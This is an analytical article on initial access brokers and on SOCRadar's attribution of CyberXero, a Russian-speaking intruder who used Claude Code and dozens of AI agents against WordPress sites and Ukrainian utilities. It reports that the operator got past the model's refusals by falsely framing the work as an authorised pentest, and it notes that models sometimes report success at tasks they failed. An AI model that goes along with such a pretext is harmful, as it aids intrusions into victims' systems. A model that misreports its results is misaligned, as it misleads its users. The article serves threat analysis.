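# CyberXero: SOCRadar's profile of a Russian-speaking initial access broker

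## Initial access brokers and how they work

An initial access broker is a criminal who breaks into organisations' computer systems and sells the access to others, who carry out the attack. Many buyers are ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. Data thieves and state-backed groups also buy access. In October 2026 the threat intelligence company SOCRadar labelled CyberXero, a Russian-speaking intruder, an initial access broker. CyberXero had broken into WordPress websites and Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

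An initial access broker sells a working way into an organisation's systems, such as a stolen login or a hidden control page on its web server. The trade exists because breaking in and making money from a break-in are different jobs. A ransomware crew that buys access avoids weeks of probing, and the broker gets paid without negotiating with a victim.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, defines an initial access group as one that routinely hands its access to someone else. The group still counts if it first moves around the victim's network or gathers some data, as long as the hand-over is the goal. Talos says "group" rather than "broker" because some of these actors work for states and don't really broker anything. The definition therefore depends on what the intruder does after the break-in, which is usually the part outsiders see least.

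### One sale from start to finish

In June 2021, a Romanian named Catalin Dragomir got into a computer on the network of Oregon's Office of Emergency Management and sold the access. The crime was small compared with others in the trade, but US prosecutors documented the sale itself, which is rare.

Brokers often start without a particular victim in mind. Google Cloud describes groups that use high-volume, opportunistic methods to gain footholds at many organisations, then sell them or hand them on. These methods can include scanning the internet for servers that run software with a known flaw. Scanning is easy to automate, and some intruders now use AI agents for it, including CyberXero, which used dozens. These agents are language models that run tools and take several steps towards a goal, here under an operator's direction.

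Brokers can also get in with stolen passwords, without hacking any servers. Malware on an employee's computer collects saved passwords into a file called a log, which criminals sell for $5 to $50. According to SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026), a broker buys the log, checks whether any company passwords in it still work, and resells the ones that do for far more.

Once inside, the broker has to keep the access working until a buyer turns up. A password change or a software update can end it, so intruders often leave a web shell, a small program hidden on a web server that lets them run commands remotely and stays in place after the owner fixes the original flaw. They also commonly use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals widely misuse to control compromised machines. CyberXero had both. Some brokers also use the time to gain more privileges on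 the network. More than 70% of the listings studied in *Compromise for Sale*, the security company Rapid7's report on three criminal forums, included user privileges along with the access. Rapid7 takes this as a sign that brokers stay in the network longer to raise the price.

The broker then advertises the access. Dragomir, under the name "inthematrixl", offered administrative credentials for the Oregon office on a criminal platform, as Smalley reported in *Romanian national sentenced to more than 4 years*. A listing may also give the victim's location, estimated revenue and security software, according to the security company ZeroFox.

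Buyers have no reason to trust these claims, so the seller must prove them. Dragomir logged in to the network several times to show that the access worked. He sent screenshots and an employee's login details, date of birth and Social Security number. The price was $3,000 in Bitcoin, according to SecurityWeek's *Romanian Hacker Pleads Guilty to Selling Access to US State Network*. A US court sentenced him to 56 months in prison in May 2026, according to the US Justice Department's *Romanian National Sentenced for Selling Access to Networks* (2026). Marketplaces reduce mistrust with escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods are verified.

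The case of Aleksei Volkov better shows what buyers do with the access. Volkov, a 26-year-old from St. Petersburg, found weaknesses in company networks and sold access to ransomware groups, including one called Yanluowang. The buyers encrypted the victims' data and demanded ransoms, sometimes of tens of millions of dollars, in return for unlocking it and not publishing what they had copied. Actual losses were over $9 million, according to the US Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. Volkov received an 81-month prison sentence.

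Other buyers include fraudsters, who want access to retailers for the card numbers and customer details on their systems. States may also buy access, for example to read a ministry's mail unnoticed for a year or to wipe its machines.

*M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between the first break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Twenty-two seconds is too short to negotiate a sale on a forum. In these cases, the broker already has an arrangement with the second group and installs that group's malware during the break-in.

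### Goods and prices

Brokers mostly offer the kind of remote access employees use to work from home. In the second half of 2025, the most common offer was a login for RDP, the Windows system for controlling a computer remotely, at 21.2%. Logins for VPNs, which are encrypted connections into a company's network, made up 12.8% of offers, and logins for RDWeb, which opens remote desktops through a browser, made up 11.2%. These figures come from Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), which covers 530 sale threads on five forums. For government victims, the most common offer was access to administrator panels, the control pages of websites and other systems. On one forum, Breached, brokers mainly offered shells and other ways to run commands on a victim's server.

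A login's privileges matter as much as its type. Among offers that specified a privilege level, about 43% were for an ordinary staff account on the company's network, and about 32% were for a domain administrator's account, which controls practically every machine on the network. Buyers pay more for administrator accounts and for access to rich victims. They also pay more for recently tested access and for access that gets past multi-factor authentication, the extra code or prompt that follows a password.

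It is hard to say how much access costs. Rapid7's average asking price was $113,275, about forty times the $2,726 of a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample. One of them, DarkForums, had asking prices far above all the rest. On RAMP, the other added forum, the average was about $6,400, and two sellers had posted nearly four fifths of the threads. SOCRadar's index puts most listings in the low thousands of dollars, with access to large enterprises reaching six figures. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports a finding by the crime prevention firm Darkweb IQ that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Darkweb IQ blames a glut of cheap access that is of little use to buyers.

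If all 530 threads had sold at Rapid7's average price, buyers would have paid about $60 million in six months. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in all of 2025. That total excludes wallets the company has not yet tied to a broker, so the true sum is higher, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the six-figure averages reflect what a few sellers hope to get. A decent corporate foothold more likely sells for a few thousand dollars, and a poor one for a few hundred. A login to one small shop's website would presumably sell for close to the minimum, so a broker would need to sell a great many to make a living from them.

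The $14 million is also less than 2% of the roughly $820 million that Chainalysis traced to ransomware groups in the same year. Most of the money in this market goes to whoever carries out the extortion, so a successful broker has a constant incentive to do more than sell access.

### The broker's neighbours

Initial access brokers most closely resemble ransomware affiliates. Like brokers, affiliates find vulnerable systems and break in, but they then deploy ransomware that someone else has written and split the ransom with its developers. The developers of LockBit, once among the largest such operations, kept 20%, according to an FBI agent's statement published by the US Justice Department (2023). Affiliates also use encryptors, the programs that lock a victim's files, which someone who only sells access has little use for. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*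 (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found 46 builds of encryptors on seven exposed servers that it linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups.

Volkov's case shows how little can separate selling access from taking part in an attack. He took either a flat fee or a percentage of the ransom, according to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison*, and in his plea he admitted that he and his co-conspirators had together stolen data and deployed ransomware. Prosecutors still called him a broker, but the term describes his specialty, not the full extent of what he was party to.

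A seller of stolen data provides a copy of the data, such as names and phone numbers at $1 to $4 a record on SOCRadar's index, but no access to the system it came from. A payment-card thief uses stolen card numbers or sells them, at prices starting at about $5. Both may break in the same way an access broker does. An intruder with an administrator's login to an online shop can sell the login immediately or stay for months collecting customers' card numbers, and the break-in itself looks the same either way.

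State intrusion teams are harder to tell apart from criminal brokers because their tools and methods overlap heavily, so Talos compares their habits instead. State teams choose targets that matter to their government, whereas criminals attack widely and hit such targets mostly by chance. Criminal brokers tend to steal only credentials, as one that Talos tracks as ToyMaker did when it broke into high-value organisations. State teams pass access along privately, often to the same partner each time, and they can wait, while criminals want to sell before the access stops working. In one campaign that Talos attributes to an Iranian group, more than a year passed between the break-in and the hand-over.

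Talos presents these only as indicators, and they become less reliable when criminals and states trade with each other. A research summary published by AVAR, an association of anti-malware researchers, describes states that buy from criminal brokers, and opportunists who resell access to their best victims to governments and sell the rest on the black market. Those opportunists may not fit neatly into either the criminal or the state category.

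Some intruders, such as Dragomir, sell access and also keep the data. The Justice Department says that he sold access to the networks of numerous other US victims, while SecurityWeek reports that he admitted selling information from at least ten other organisations. On Talos's test he was a broker if he routinely handed access over, whatever else he took. That seems right, but it means that possessing stolen records doesn't establish that an intruder sold access to anybody. A few records may be a sample to show buyers, as in the Oregon sale. A full copy of a database is more than any buyer needs as proof, and suggests that the intruder had another business alongside selling access, or instead of it.

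### How to recognise a broker

Attribution means judging who is behind an intrusion, whether that is a type of actor or a specific person or state. Calling an unknown intruder a broker identifies only the type of actor, but it still requires evidence that the intruder sells access.

The best evidence that a broker sells access is a witnessed sale. According to the US Justice Department, a seller called "r1z" sold an undercover officer access to the networks of at least 50 companies for cryptocurrency in May 2023. Few private security companies will ever have such conclusive evidence.

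A forum listing is the next kind of evidence, but sellers can lie about what they hold, and an analyst has to connect the forum name to the intruder. Rapid7 found a "BigBro" on one forum and a "Big-Bro" on another and concluded only that they were likely the same user. A listing that matches a known victim and appears shortly after the break-in is strong evidence. The absence of a listing is much weaker evidence, because brokers in many cases deliver a partner's malware directly and never advertise, according to SecurityWeek's report on Mandiant's findings.

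Private talks with buyers can be better evidence than a public advertisement, especially if the two sides discuss a named victim and a price, but without a sale they show only intent. Payments show that some kind of deal went through, and blockchain records are public, but a $3,000 Bitcoin transfer looks the same whether it bought a login, a database or malware. A payment becomes persuasive when it matches a conversation or a listing.

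Analysts can also work backwards from victims. If one intruder breaks in and a different group later attacks the same organisation, the first may have sold access to the second. Cisco Talos connected ToyMaker with the Cactus ransomware group this way. The inference is strong when the second group gets in using the first one's web shell or stolen passwords, and stronger when this happens at several victims. A single overlap is weak evidence, because unrelated intruders may have scanned for and exploited the same well-known flaw.

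Analysts can sometimes read an intruder's own files in an open directory, a folder on a server that anyone on the internet can browse without a password. Criminals leave these folders exposed by mistake, as CyberXero did. The files can reveal tools, targets and stolen data in great detail, which makes them a very good record of how someone breaks in. They are evidence of brokering only if they also include something about buyers, because a long list of compromised websites could belong to a broker, or to a card thief or ransomware affiliate who is partway through an attack.

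## Who SOCRadar says CyberXero is, and the evidence for it

SOCRadar learned about CyberXero from an open directory the intruder had left online, and published its report in the week before 12 October 2026. According to The Hacker News, SOCRadar describes CyberXero as a Russian-speaking, financially motivated initial access broker who had been active since at least July 2026 and was still active when the report appeared.

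Some of these five claims could be right while others are wrong. For example, a Russian speaker who wants money might never sell access. The broker claim is the hardest to support because it requires evidence about buyers. The other four concern the intruder's language, motive and dates, and an intruder's own working folder is about as good a source on those as analysts get.

### What the folder contained

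SOCRadar found the live working folder on CyberXero's main machine, a Linux workstation. It held logs of AI sessions, scripts with access tokens in plain text, attack tools, reconnaissance results, configuration files for AI agents, and data copied from victims. By contrast, analysts usually see a break-in from the victim's side, where they find a web shell, perhaps some malware, and the address of a server the attacker may already have abandoned.

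The session logs are the most unusual of these. CyberXero coordinated much of the work through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and so typed out plans that another intruder might never have written down. Such logs can show what an operator wanted done and in what order, but they are poor evidence of whether the operator was telling the truth. To get around the model's refusals, CyberXero described the work as an "authorized pentest on my own infrastructure", a pentest being a simulated attack that the target has agreed to. CyberXero may also have made up any customer or employer mentioned in the logs. The model's replies need checking too, since language models sometimes report success at tasks they have failed.

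An access token works like a password that a program uses to log in to an account, and anyone who holds it can use that account. Tokens in a script can therefore tie an attack to a particular account at, say, a cloud provider or an AI company. That company may know who pays for the account, but a private researcher normally can't find out, so the tokens are probably more useful to the police than to SOCRadar. The account may also be in a false name or belong to another victim.

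Attack tools are weak evidence of who is using them, because most intruders rely on tools that other people wrote. The security company CloudSEK examined the exposed server of another Russian-speaking operator and found that most of the exploit code was copied unmodified from public sources, with the original credits still in several of the copies. ThreatRoundup's *A Crew Left Its Servers Open, Exposing Hospital and Law-Firm Targets* (2026) describes a case in which the security company Hunt.io concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using a toolkit written by a Russian speaker. Someone who saw only the toolkit could easily have got the crew's language wrong.

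Reconnaissance results show which organisations an intruder looked at, and these can be very different from the ones it broke into. Cisco Talos examined 6,360 files on a server belonging to a group it calls UAT-10147, which had scanned more than 650,000 systems with AI-built tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success*, the group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 machines with one type of hosting control panel, or about 0.2%. If SOCRadar had found only CyberXero's target lists, it could have said very little about actual victims.

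The agent configurations have a similar limit. They can show how CyberXero divided the work among 51 specialised agents, but not whether CyberXero ever ran them.

Stolen data is the best evidence of a break-in if the intruder took it directly from the victim. But old leaks circulate for years, and an intruder could have bought a database of Ukrainian names. A match with other files helps to rule that out. IntelFusions' *Exposed server spills hacker's 14 months of attacks* (2026) describes such a match, which the security company Group-IB found on the server of an intruder it calls DarkLunnen. DarkLunnen's attack script created an administrator account called "service" on victims' firewalls. The server also held a Romanian organisation's firewall configuration, whose header named the user "service". DarkLunnen took ten VPN passwords from that file, and the server's command history shows later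 attempts to connect to the organisation's VPN. Because the script, the file and the commands agree, it is hard to believe that DarkLunnen got the file from somebody else.

SOCRadar counts the data theft from four Ukrainian organisations as confirmed. A match like the one at the Romanian organisation would justify calling it confirmed, as would confirmation from the victims. Finding the records in CyberXero's folder would be weaker evidence on its own, although the folder may well have held logs of the theft too.

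### The name and the number of people

The Hacker News writes that the actor is "codenamed" CyberXero, which suggests that SOCRadar chose the name. Security companies routinely invent names for intruders they can't identify, as Group-IB did with DarkLunnen. But companies sometimes adopt an alias they find in the files, and CyberXero looks like a username a hacker would pick.

If CyberXero is the intruder's own alias, analysts can search for it on criminal forums and might find old posts, customers and complaints. A codename assigned by SOCRadar would lead them only back to SOCRadar. A codename is more likely given the available wording, so analysts could find no "CyberXero" on the forums even if the intruder sells there.

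It is also unclear whether CyberXero is one person or a team. "Threat actor", the usual term in such reports, can mean either. A single primary workstation suggests that one person was in charge, or at least at the keyboard. CyberXero was attacking websites around the world while also working by hand on Ukrainian energy companies. Work on that scale might once have pointed to a team, but AI agents have made scale much weaker evidence of one.

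A second case from CloudSEK shows how much one operator may now be able to do. The company found the exposed home folder of a Chinese-speaking, financially motivated operator who ran several AI coding agents, including Claude Code, and sent them tasks over Telegram. This operator also ran two campaigns at once, one against anything vulnerable on the internet and one against cryptocurrency organisations. CloudSEK attributes all of this activity to a single operator.

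One person could have run both of CyberXero's campaigns, or two people could have shared a workstation. Checking the session logs for separate working hours or noticeably different ways of writing instructions might show which is true.

### Russian-speaking

SOCRadar's claim that CyberXero speaks Russian is probably right. CyberXero directed AI agents for weeks, which would have left a lot of the operator's own writing in the logs SOCRadar had. The Hacker News doesn't explain how SOCRadar identified the language, but instructions typed in Russian would be the obvious basis.

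CloudSEK explained why it concluded with high confidence that the operator it studied, whom it also considers an access broker, speaks Russian. Everything the operator had personally written was in Russian, including tool documentation and campaign logs. Cyrillic letters appeared in the middle of commands where the operator had used the wrong keyboard layout. Activity clustered in the evening, Moscow time, and the operator's encrypted connection ended at infrastructure consistent with this.

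The keyboard slips are the most persuasive item on that list because few people would think to fake a typing mistake halfway through a command, while anyone can put Russian comments in a script. The working hours are much weaker evidence. Belarus and Turkey keep the same time as Moscow, and someone who hacks in the evening may have a day job or may get up late.

AI agents have weakened some of the older methods of identifying an author. Analysts compare the comments, names and habitual errors in pieces of code to judge whether the same person wrote them, but when a model writes the code, these features come from the model. Talos saw strong signs of AI help in more than 200 of UAT-10147's files. A model will also write comments in whatever language the operator requests, so Russian comments in a script from CyberXero's folder would be weaker evidence that CyberXero speaks Russian than an instruction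 CyberXero typed in Russian.

Even if a log file shows for certain that an operator speaks Russian, it doesn't establish the operator's nationality or employer, though the war makes it easy to assume that the operator is Russian and works for Russia. Tens of millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, including many Ukrainians, and a Russian speaker may work alone, for a criminal group or for a government. Group-IB kept to this distinction with DarkLunnen, whose targets included Ukrainian defence and aviation organisations. It called the operator Russian-speaking but, according to IntelFusions, did not establish a nationality, state affiliation or link to a known group.

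### Financially motivated

The published evidence for a financial motive is circumstantial. CyberXero's automated campaign scanned and exploited WordPress sites and online shops to get access and payment data, both of which criminals can sell. SOCRadar also identified eight machines with different roles in the operation and labelled some of them "monetisation infrastructure".

That label is already a conclusion about motive, so its value as evidence depends on what the servers did. A server that collected card numbers from shop checkouts would be strong evidence of a financial motive. The label would be more of a guess if a server only stored stolen databases, because spies need to store those too.

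The evidence also bears mainly on one of the two campaigns. An intruder who takes payment data from online shops almost certainly wants money, but that doesn't show that money was the reason for CyberXero's targeted campaign, which was run by hand against selected Ukrainian energy and infrastructure organisations, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. Someone who makes money from one campaign could use the same tools in another for a different reason. They could also be paid to run the second campaign, in which case "financially motivated" would be accurate but wouldn't identify the customer.

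A financial motive doesn't show what business a group is in either. Hunt.io judged that the Chinese-speaking crew with the Russian speaker's toolkit was also after money, but its main business seemed to be gambling and spam, with break-ins as a sideline.

### Active since at least July 2026

A start date taken from files is the latest date on which the activity could have begun. If the oldest reliable trace of CyberXero is from July 2026, the intruder was active by then and may have started years earlier. The Hacker News' wording, "since at least July 2026", allows for this.

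The month may have more to do with WordPress than with CyberXero. On 17 July, WordPress fixed wp2shell, a flaw that let attackers run code on a standard installation without logging in. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress core in nearly a decade. SOCRadar's *WordPress wp2shell Vulnerability (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026) reports that by 20 July attackers were exploiting it and anyone could download a working exploit from GitHub.

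CyberXero's wp2shell attacks began no earlier than mid-July, unless the intruder knew about the flaw before the public did. If they are also the oldest attacks in the folder, then a campaign began in July. That date doesn't show much about when CyberXero's career began, because a newcomer and a veteran would both have had good reason to start using wp2shell that week.

Some details hint at a longer history, though none is strong evidence. Setting up eight machines with separate roles and configuring 51 agents suggests experience, but an AI agent can do much of the configuration, and a capable beginner might have managed it in a few weeks. CyberXero may also have moved to a new workstation in July and left the old records behind. Other exposed servers have held longer records. DarkLunnen's command histories covered more than 14 months, and those of the operator CloudSEK studied went back to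 mid-2025.

File dates can be too late or too early. Copying a file may reset its date to the day of the copy, while a downloaded tool may keep the date its author last changed it, which can be long before the intruder got it. Times recorded inside a session log are more reliable, especially if they match the victim's server logs. SOCRadar's July date would be very reliable if it were based on such a match, and reasonably reliable if it were based on the session logs alone.

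SOCRadar described the folder as a live working directory and the campaign as ongoing, which suggests that it saw recent activity. Group-IB had very direct evidence of this kind for DarkLunnen, because the last command on DarkLunnen's server was dated the day the researchers discovered it. In CyberXero's case, "ongoing" means as of early October 2026. CyberXero had good reason to abandon the servers and change tools after SOCRadar published, so a claim that the intruder is still active would need newer evidence.

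### How the attribution could be wrong

Intruders sometimes plant false clues about who they are. YoroTrooper, an espionage group with links to Kazakhstan, hosted most of its servers in Azerbaijan to seem based there, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Kazakhstan-linked YoroTrooper cyber spies target CIS countries*. Renting a server in another country costs almost nothing. Fluent Russian used to be harder to fake, but a language model can now write it.

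Still, a staged folder seems unlikely. It exposed CyberXero's tokens, tools and stolen data, whereas a few Russian comments in malware would have laid a false trail without exposing any of that. Carelessness explains the folder better, particularly since the scripts inside had tokens in plain text, a basic security mistake. This kind of carelessness is also common. In October 2026, the same month as the CyberXero report, Ahmed reported that SOCRadar had found the ransomware affiliates' seven servers. By early December, the DarkLunnen, Hunt.io and UAT-10147 servers had also been reported.

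A more ordinary error would be to treat two people as one. Criminals rent servers and services from each other, and several people can use the same machine, at once or in turn. Of CyberXero's eight machines, the workstation is probably the least likely to have been shared, because it held a working folder. The servers that delivered malicious files, or those that SOCRadar associates with making money, could belong to someone CyberXero does business with. If a key on the workstation opened another server, that would show that CyberXero could use the server, but not that CyberXero owned it or was its only user.

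This matters most for the claim that one actor ran both campaigns. CloudSEK faced the same problem with its Russian-speaking operator, who broke into companies in more than a dozen countries and also collected material from Ukrainian defence organisations. It attributed both activities to the same operator because they shared a rented server, a server for controlling compromised machines, encrypted tunnels and a set of tools. SOCRadar needs a similar overlap to support its claim. If the session logs for the WordPress attacks and the Ukrainian work were in the same folder and contained similar instructions, one operator or one close-knit team is by far the simplest explanation. The Hacker News describes the AI agents as running on the primary workstation and handling both scanning and the work that follows a break-in. That fits a single operation but doesn't show who typed the instructions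 for each campaign.

SOCRadar may also have seen only part of the operation. In the DarkLunnen case, Group-IB copied only 35 of the 457 files on the server, about 3.1 gigabytes, before the directory went offline. CyberXero's open directory exposed the folder of one workstation, but the intruder had other machines and presumably a phone. Missing material does little to undermine what SOCRadar found, such as a stolen database, but it makes conclusions about what was absent much less certain. Even if the folder contained no ransomware or instructions from a government, CyberXero might have had them elsewhere.

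### SOCRadar as the source

SOCRadar sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and what they know about a customer. Its products monitor criminal forums and markets, map the systems a company has exposed to the internet, protect against impersonation, and use AI agents to hunt for threats, according to its home page, *Extended Threat Intelligence Platform*. The company has separate sales pages for energy companies and online retailers, the industries that CyberXero attacked.

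A report about an AI-assisted criminal who threatens both industries is therefore good marketing. That is no reason to think SOCRadar invented anything, since most public research on cybercrime comes from companies with something to sell, and a company caught making up a threat actor would lose customers. The incentive is more likely to affect what SOCRadar emphasises and which label it chooses. "Initial access broker" is a recognised category that customers already worry about, so it makes a better headline than a description of an intruder whose business model is uncertain.

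The press coverage adds little independent support. On 12 October, the same day as The Hacker News' article, Paganini (2026), in *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records*, and Jungco (2026), in *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft*, gave the same total for the stolen records. By 13 October, Пушкар (2026) had reported the story to Ukrainian readers in *Витік даних 628 тис. українців*, which credits SOCRadar for its figures. All four outlets were passing on SOCRadar's findings, and no other company appears to have published its own examination of CyberXero's files.

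It is also hard to tell from the coverage how confident SOCRadar is. Threat analysts often grade their confidence in each judgement. CloudSEK had high confidence that the operator it described was a Russian-speaking access broker, and moderate-to-high confidence that the Ukrainian part of the work was state-linked intelligence collection. It declined to say which Russian service might benefit. The Hacker News says that CyberXero "is assessed" to have been active since July, and gives the actor's language, motive and trade in a single description without grading any of them. The three are probably not equally well supported, since a language is much easier to recognise than a business, but a reader could easily assume that they are.

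A second examination might well produce a different profile of CyberXero. CloudSEK's Russian-speaking operator and Group-IB's DarkLunnen may be the same person. Both used a modified version of the same public exploit against the same flaw in FortiGate firewalls, ran the same tool for copying source code from exposed servers, and targeted Ukrainian defence organisations. If they are the same person, two competent companies drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. CloudSEK saw an access broker whose work also served a state, while Group-IB described only a Russian-speaking operator of unknown nationality and affiliation.

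The best checks on SOCRadar's profile would come from parties with their own records. The four Ukrainian organisations could compare the stolen data with their databases and look for the break-ins in their server logs. Anthropic could examine the account behind the Claude Code sessions, including when it was opened and how its owner paid. That might settle the start date and perhaps the number of people involved.

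## The two campaigns CyberXero ran

CyberXero got into far more systems through the automated campaign against WordPress sites and online shops than through the targeted one in Ukraine. But about 90% of the stolen personal records that SOCRadar counted came from one victim of the targeted campaign, the heating provider in Kharkiv.

### The automated campaign

WordPress is free software for building and running websites. A large share of the world's sites use it, including many small shops, so a single flaw gives an attacker a huge number of possible victims. Many site owners have no security staff, and some take weeks to install a fix.

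CyberXero relied on flaws that were already public. The Hacker News names three, but there may be others. Two are in WordPress itself and together make up wp2shell. The third, in a plugin called Support Board, is an SQL injection flaw, which lets attackers insert their own commands into the requests a site sends to its database. A WordPress database holds the site's user accounts as well as its pages, so an attacker who controls the database can sometimes take over the site.

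CyberXero next moved on to the administration panel, where an owner edits the site, adds users and installs plugins. On some sites, CyberXero then placed a web shell.

SOCRadar found the results of one automated run in the exposed folder. CyberXero's tools scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed access to 429 WordPress administration panels, or about 9%. They then placed 32 web shells in 61 seconds.

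A 9% success rate is high for mass scanning and probably reflects how CyberXero drew up the list. One of CyberXero's servers scanned for targets of interest, so an earlier scan may have already marked the 4,708 sites as promising. The 9% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all WordPress sites that CyberXero could have broken into.

Web shells are a fairer basis for comparing CyberXero with UAT-10147, which ran commands on about 0.2% of the hosting panels it attacked. CyberXero placed 32 web shells for 4,708 targets, a rate of 0.7%.

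It isn't entirely clear whether "access" to a panel here means that CyberXero's tools logged in as administrators or only that they found a login page that responded. Logging in is more likely, because nearly every WordPress site has a login page that anyone can open. Tools that only looked for one would have found thousands, unless most of the targets weren't WordPress sites.

The count of 429 probably comes from CyberXero's own tools, though. Such tools normally record a success when a site's reply looks right, but the reply is sometimes misleading, for instance when the site is a decoy researchers set up to attract attackers. SOCRadar is unlikely to have checked the count by logging in to 429 websites it didn't own, so the true number may be somewhat lower.

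The 32 web shells were probably on sites among the 429. They came from the same run, straight after the panels, and an administrator can usually add code to a site. But The Hacker News doesn't state this, and wp2shell works without a login, so some of the shells could be on sites whose panels CyberXero never opened. The shells could also be on fewer than 32 sites, since intruders sometimes leave a spare shell on the same site. If CyberXero's count is right and "access" means a login, the run compromised between 429 and 461 sites.

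If all 32 were among the 429, CyberXero put a shell on about one site in thirteen. Some hosting companies stop administrators from adding code, and security software may have blocked other attempts. CyberXero may also have picked out the sites worth keeping, such as shops that take payments.

These figures cover a single run. CyberXero had been active since July and had time for many more runs, so the total number of compromised websites could be much larger.

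Outside Ukraine, SOCRadar confirmed compromises in Poland, China and the Netherlands. These compromises were probably part of the automated campaign, since the targeted one concentrated on Ukraine. SOCRadar's report mentions more than 40 organisations worldwide, according to Glavpost's *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* (2026), a Russian-language article for Ukrainian readers. SOCRadar also discusses organisations that CyberXero only studied, so this figure isn't a count of victims.

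Payment data is the least documented part of the campaign. The Hacker News says it was one of the two things CyberXero was after, but the reported figures include no stolen card numbers. Many online shops run on WordPress, so the same flaws could have let CyberXero into them. But collecting card numbers takes longer than breaking in, because the intruder usually has to alter the checkout page and wait for customers to buy.

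### The targeted campaign

SOCRadar calls the Ukrainian campaign "curated" and "manual". CyberXero chose the organisations, carried out deep reconnaissance on them and then tried to break in by hand. Reconnaissance here means finding out which systems an organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run and where they might be weak. An operator who wants one particular company can look for another way in when an exploit fails, whereas mass-scanning tools move on.

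Glavpost reports that CyberXero carried out such reconnaissance on seven Ukrainian energy and utility companies, with no confirmed break-in. SOCRadar didn't name them, but it described one as the national power grid operator and another as the country's largest private energy group. Some Ukrainian outlets identified these as Ukrenergo and DTEK. Neither company had confirmed this by 13 October. Ukraine has only one national grid operator, so the first identification is probably right, but it would show only that CyberXero was interested in Ukrenergo. Reconnaissance can mean just scanning a company's public servers, which strangers do to every large company all the time.

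SOCRadar confirmed thefts from four Ukrainian organisations, including the heating provider. The press accounts don't give the other three's lines of business. If all three were energy or utility companies, CyberXero stole data from four of the eleven such companies it is known to have worked on. If none were, it stole data from one of eight, or 12.5%. That is hardly better than the 9% in the automated run, although stealing a customer database from a utility is generally harder than logging in to a small website. CyberXero may also have tried other companies and given up without leaving a trace in the folder.

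How CyberXero got into the heating provider is not public. The stolen data included the company's login logs, which may point to a website where customers manage their accounts. Such a site has to be open to the internet, so it would have been an obvious place to start. An automated scan could have found the weakness first, and CyberXero could have taken over manually once it was clear whose site it was. CyberXero worked differently in the two campaigns, but one could still have led to the other.

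The data CyberXero is known to have taken from the company is about its customers, not the equipment that runs boilers and pumps, which a utility would normally keep on separate systems. The company is accurately described as "critical infrastructure", but the reported theft doesn't show that CyberXero could have turned off the heating.

### The 628,000 records

SOCRadar counted more than 628,000 records tied to Ukrainian individuals. According to Glavpost, 564,073 of these were the heating provider's subscriber records, which contained personal details, home addresses and account numbers. That is just under 90% of the total and leaves roughly 64,000 records for the other three organisations, an average of about 21,000 each.

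CyberXero also took 213,340 entries from the heating provider's login logs, including dates and IP addresses. The 628,000 can't include all of these entries, because together with the subscriber records they come to more than 777,000. SOCRadar presumably left them out because a customer who logs in often can have dozens of entries.

Given its size, the subscriber database could plausibly be a complete customer list. Kharkiv had about 1.4 million people before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and heating companies normally keep one account per flat or house. The theft may therefore affect more people than there are records, although many of them will have left the city since the invasion.

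The login logs also make it less likely that CyberXero had merely picked up an old leak, because the leaked databases that circulate among criminals are mostly lists of people, and server logs are much less useful to a fraudster. The logs can help date the theft, because nobody can have copied them before their last entry. If that entry is from July 2026 or later, CyberXero very probably took the data directly from the company. SOCRadar could check this in the files it found.

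The Hacker News lists the heating provider as a target of the targeted campaign, so that campaign produced at least 564,073 of the records. The other 64,000 could have come from either campaign, because a Ukrainian online shop with an outdated WordPress site would also count as a Ukrainian organisation and could easily have 20,000 customers. The automated campaign could therefore have produced anywhere from none to about a tenth of the records.

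The most likely harm to subscribers is fraud. A caller who knows someone's name, address and account number can pose convincingly as the heating company and demand payment of a debt. SOCRadar also warned that names combined with home addresses put particular people at risk of more than financial loss. The login logs could make this slightly worse, since an IP address often shows roughly where a person was when they logged in, and so whether they were still in Kharkiv.

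By 13 October, a week after SOCRadar published its report, neither the victims nor Ukraine's cyber agencies had commented publicly, according to Glavpost. Their silence is weak evidence about whether the theft happened, because a country at war has good reasons to say little about its energy companies. SOCRadar also withheld the victims' names. People in Kharkiv could still guess that their heating records had been stolen, but customers of the other three organisations had no information to guess from.

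| | Automated campaign | Targeted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | WordPress sites and online shops worldwide | Selected Ukrainian energy and infrastructure organisations, including a heating provider in Kharkiv |
| Method | Scanning, public flaws, administrator access, then web shells | Deep reconnaissance, then exploitation by hand |
| Human effort | Low per site, since tools worked through thousands of targets | High per target, since the operator chose and pursued each one |
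| Known yield | 429 administration panels and 32 web shells in one run; possibly some of the 64,000 records from unidentified organisations | 564,073 subscriber records and 213,340 login entries; possibly some or all of the other 64,000 records |

As far as is known, CyberXero gained mostly access from the automated campaign and mostly data from the targeted one. It must have had some access to the heating provider's systems to copy the records, but that access could have ranged from a brief look at one database to control of the company's network.

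### The machines behind the campaigns

SOCRadar used the exposed folder to reconstruct a set of eight connected machines. They included CyberXero's Linux workstation, which held the folder, and a provisioning server, which normally means one that sets up other machines. Staging servers held payloads, the malicious programs an intruder delivers to victims' computers. The set also included the scanner and what SOCRadar labelled monetisation infrastructure. The Hacker News separately mentions a Cobalt Strike team server, the machine from which an operator controls compromised computers.

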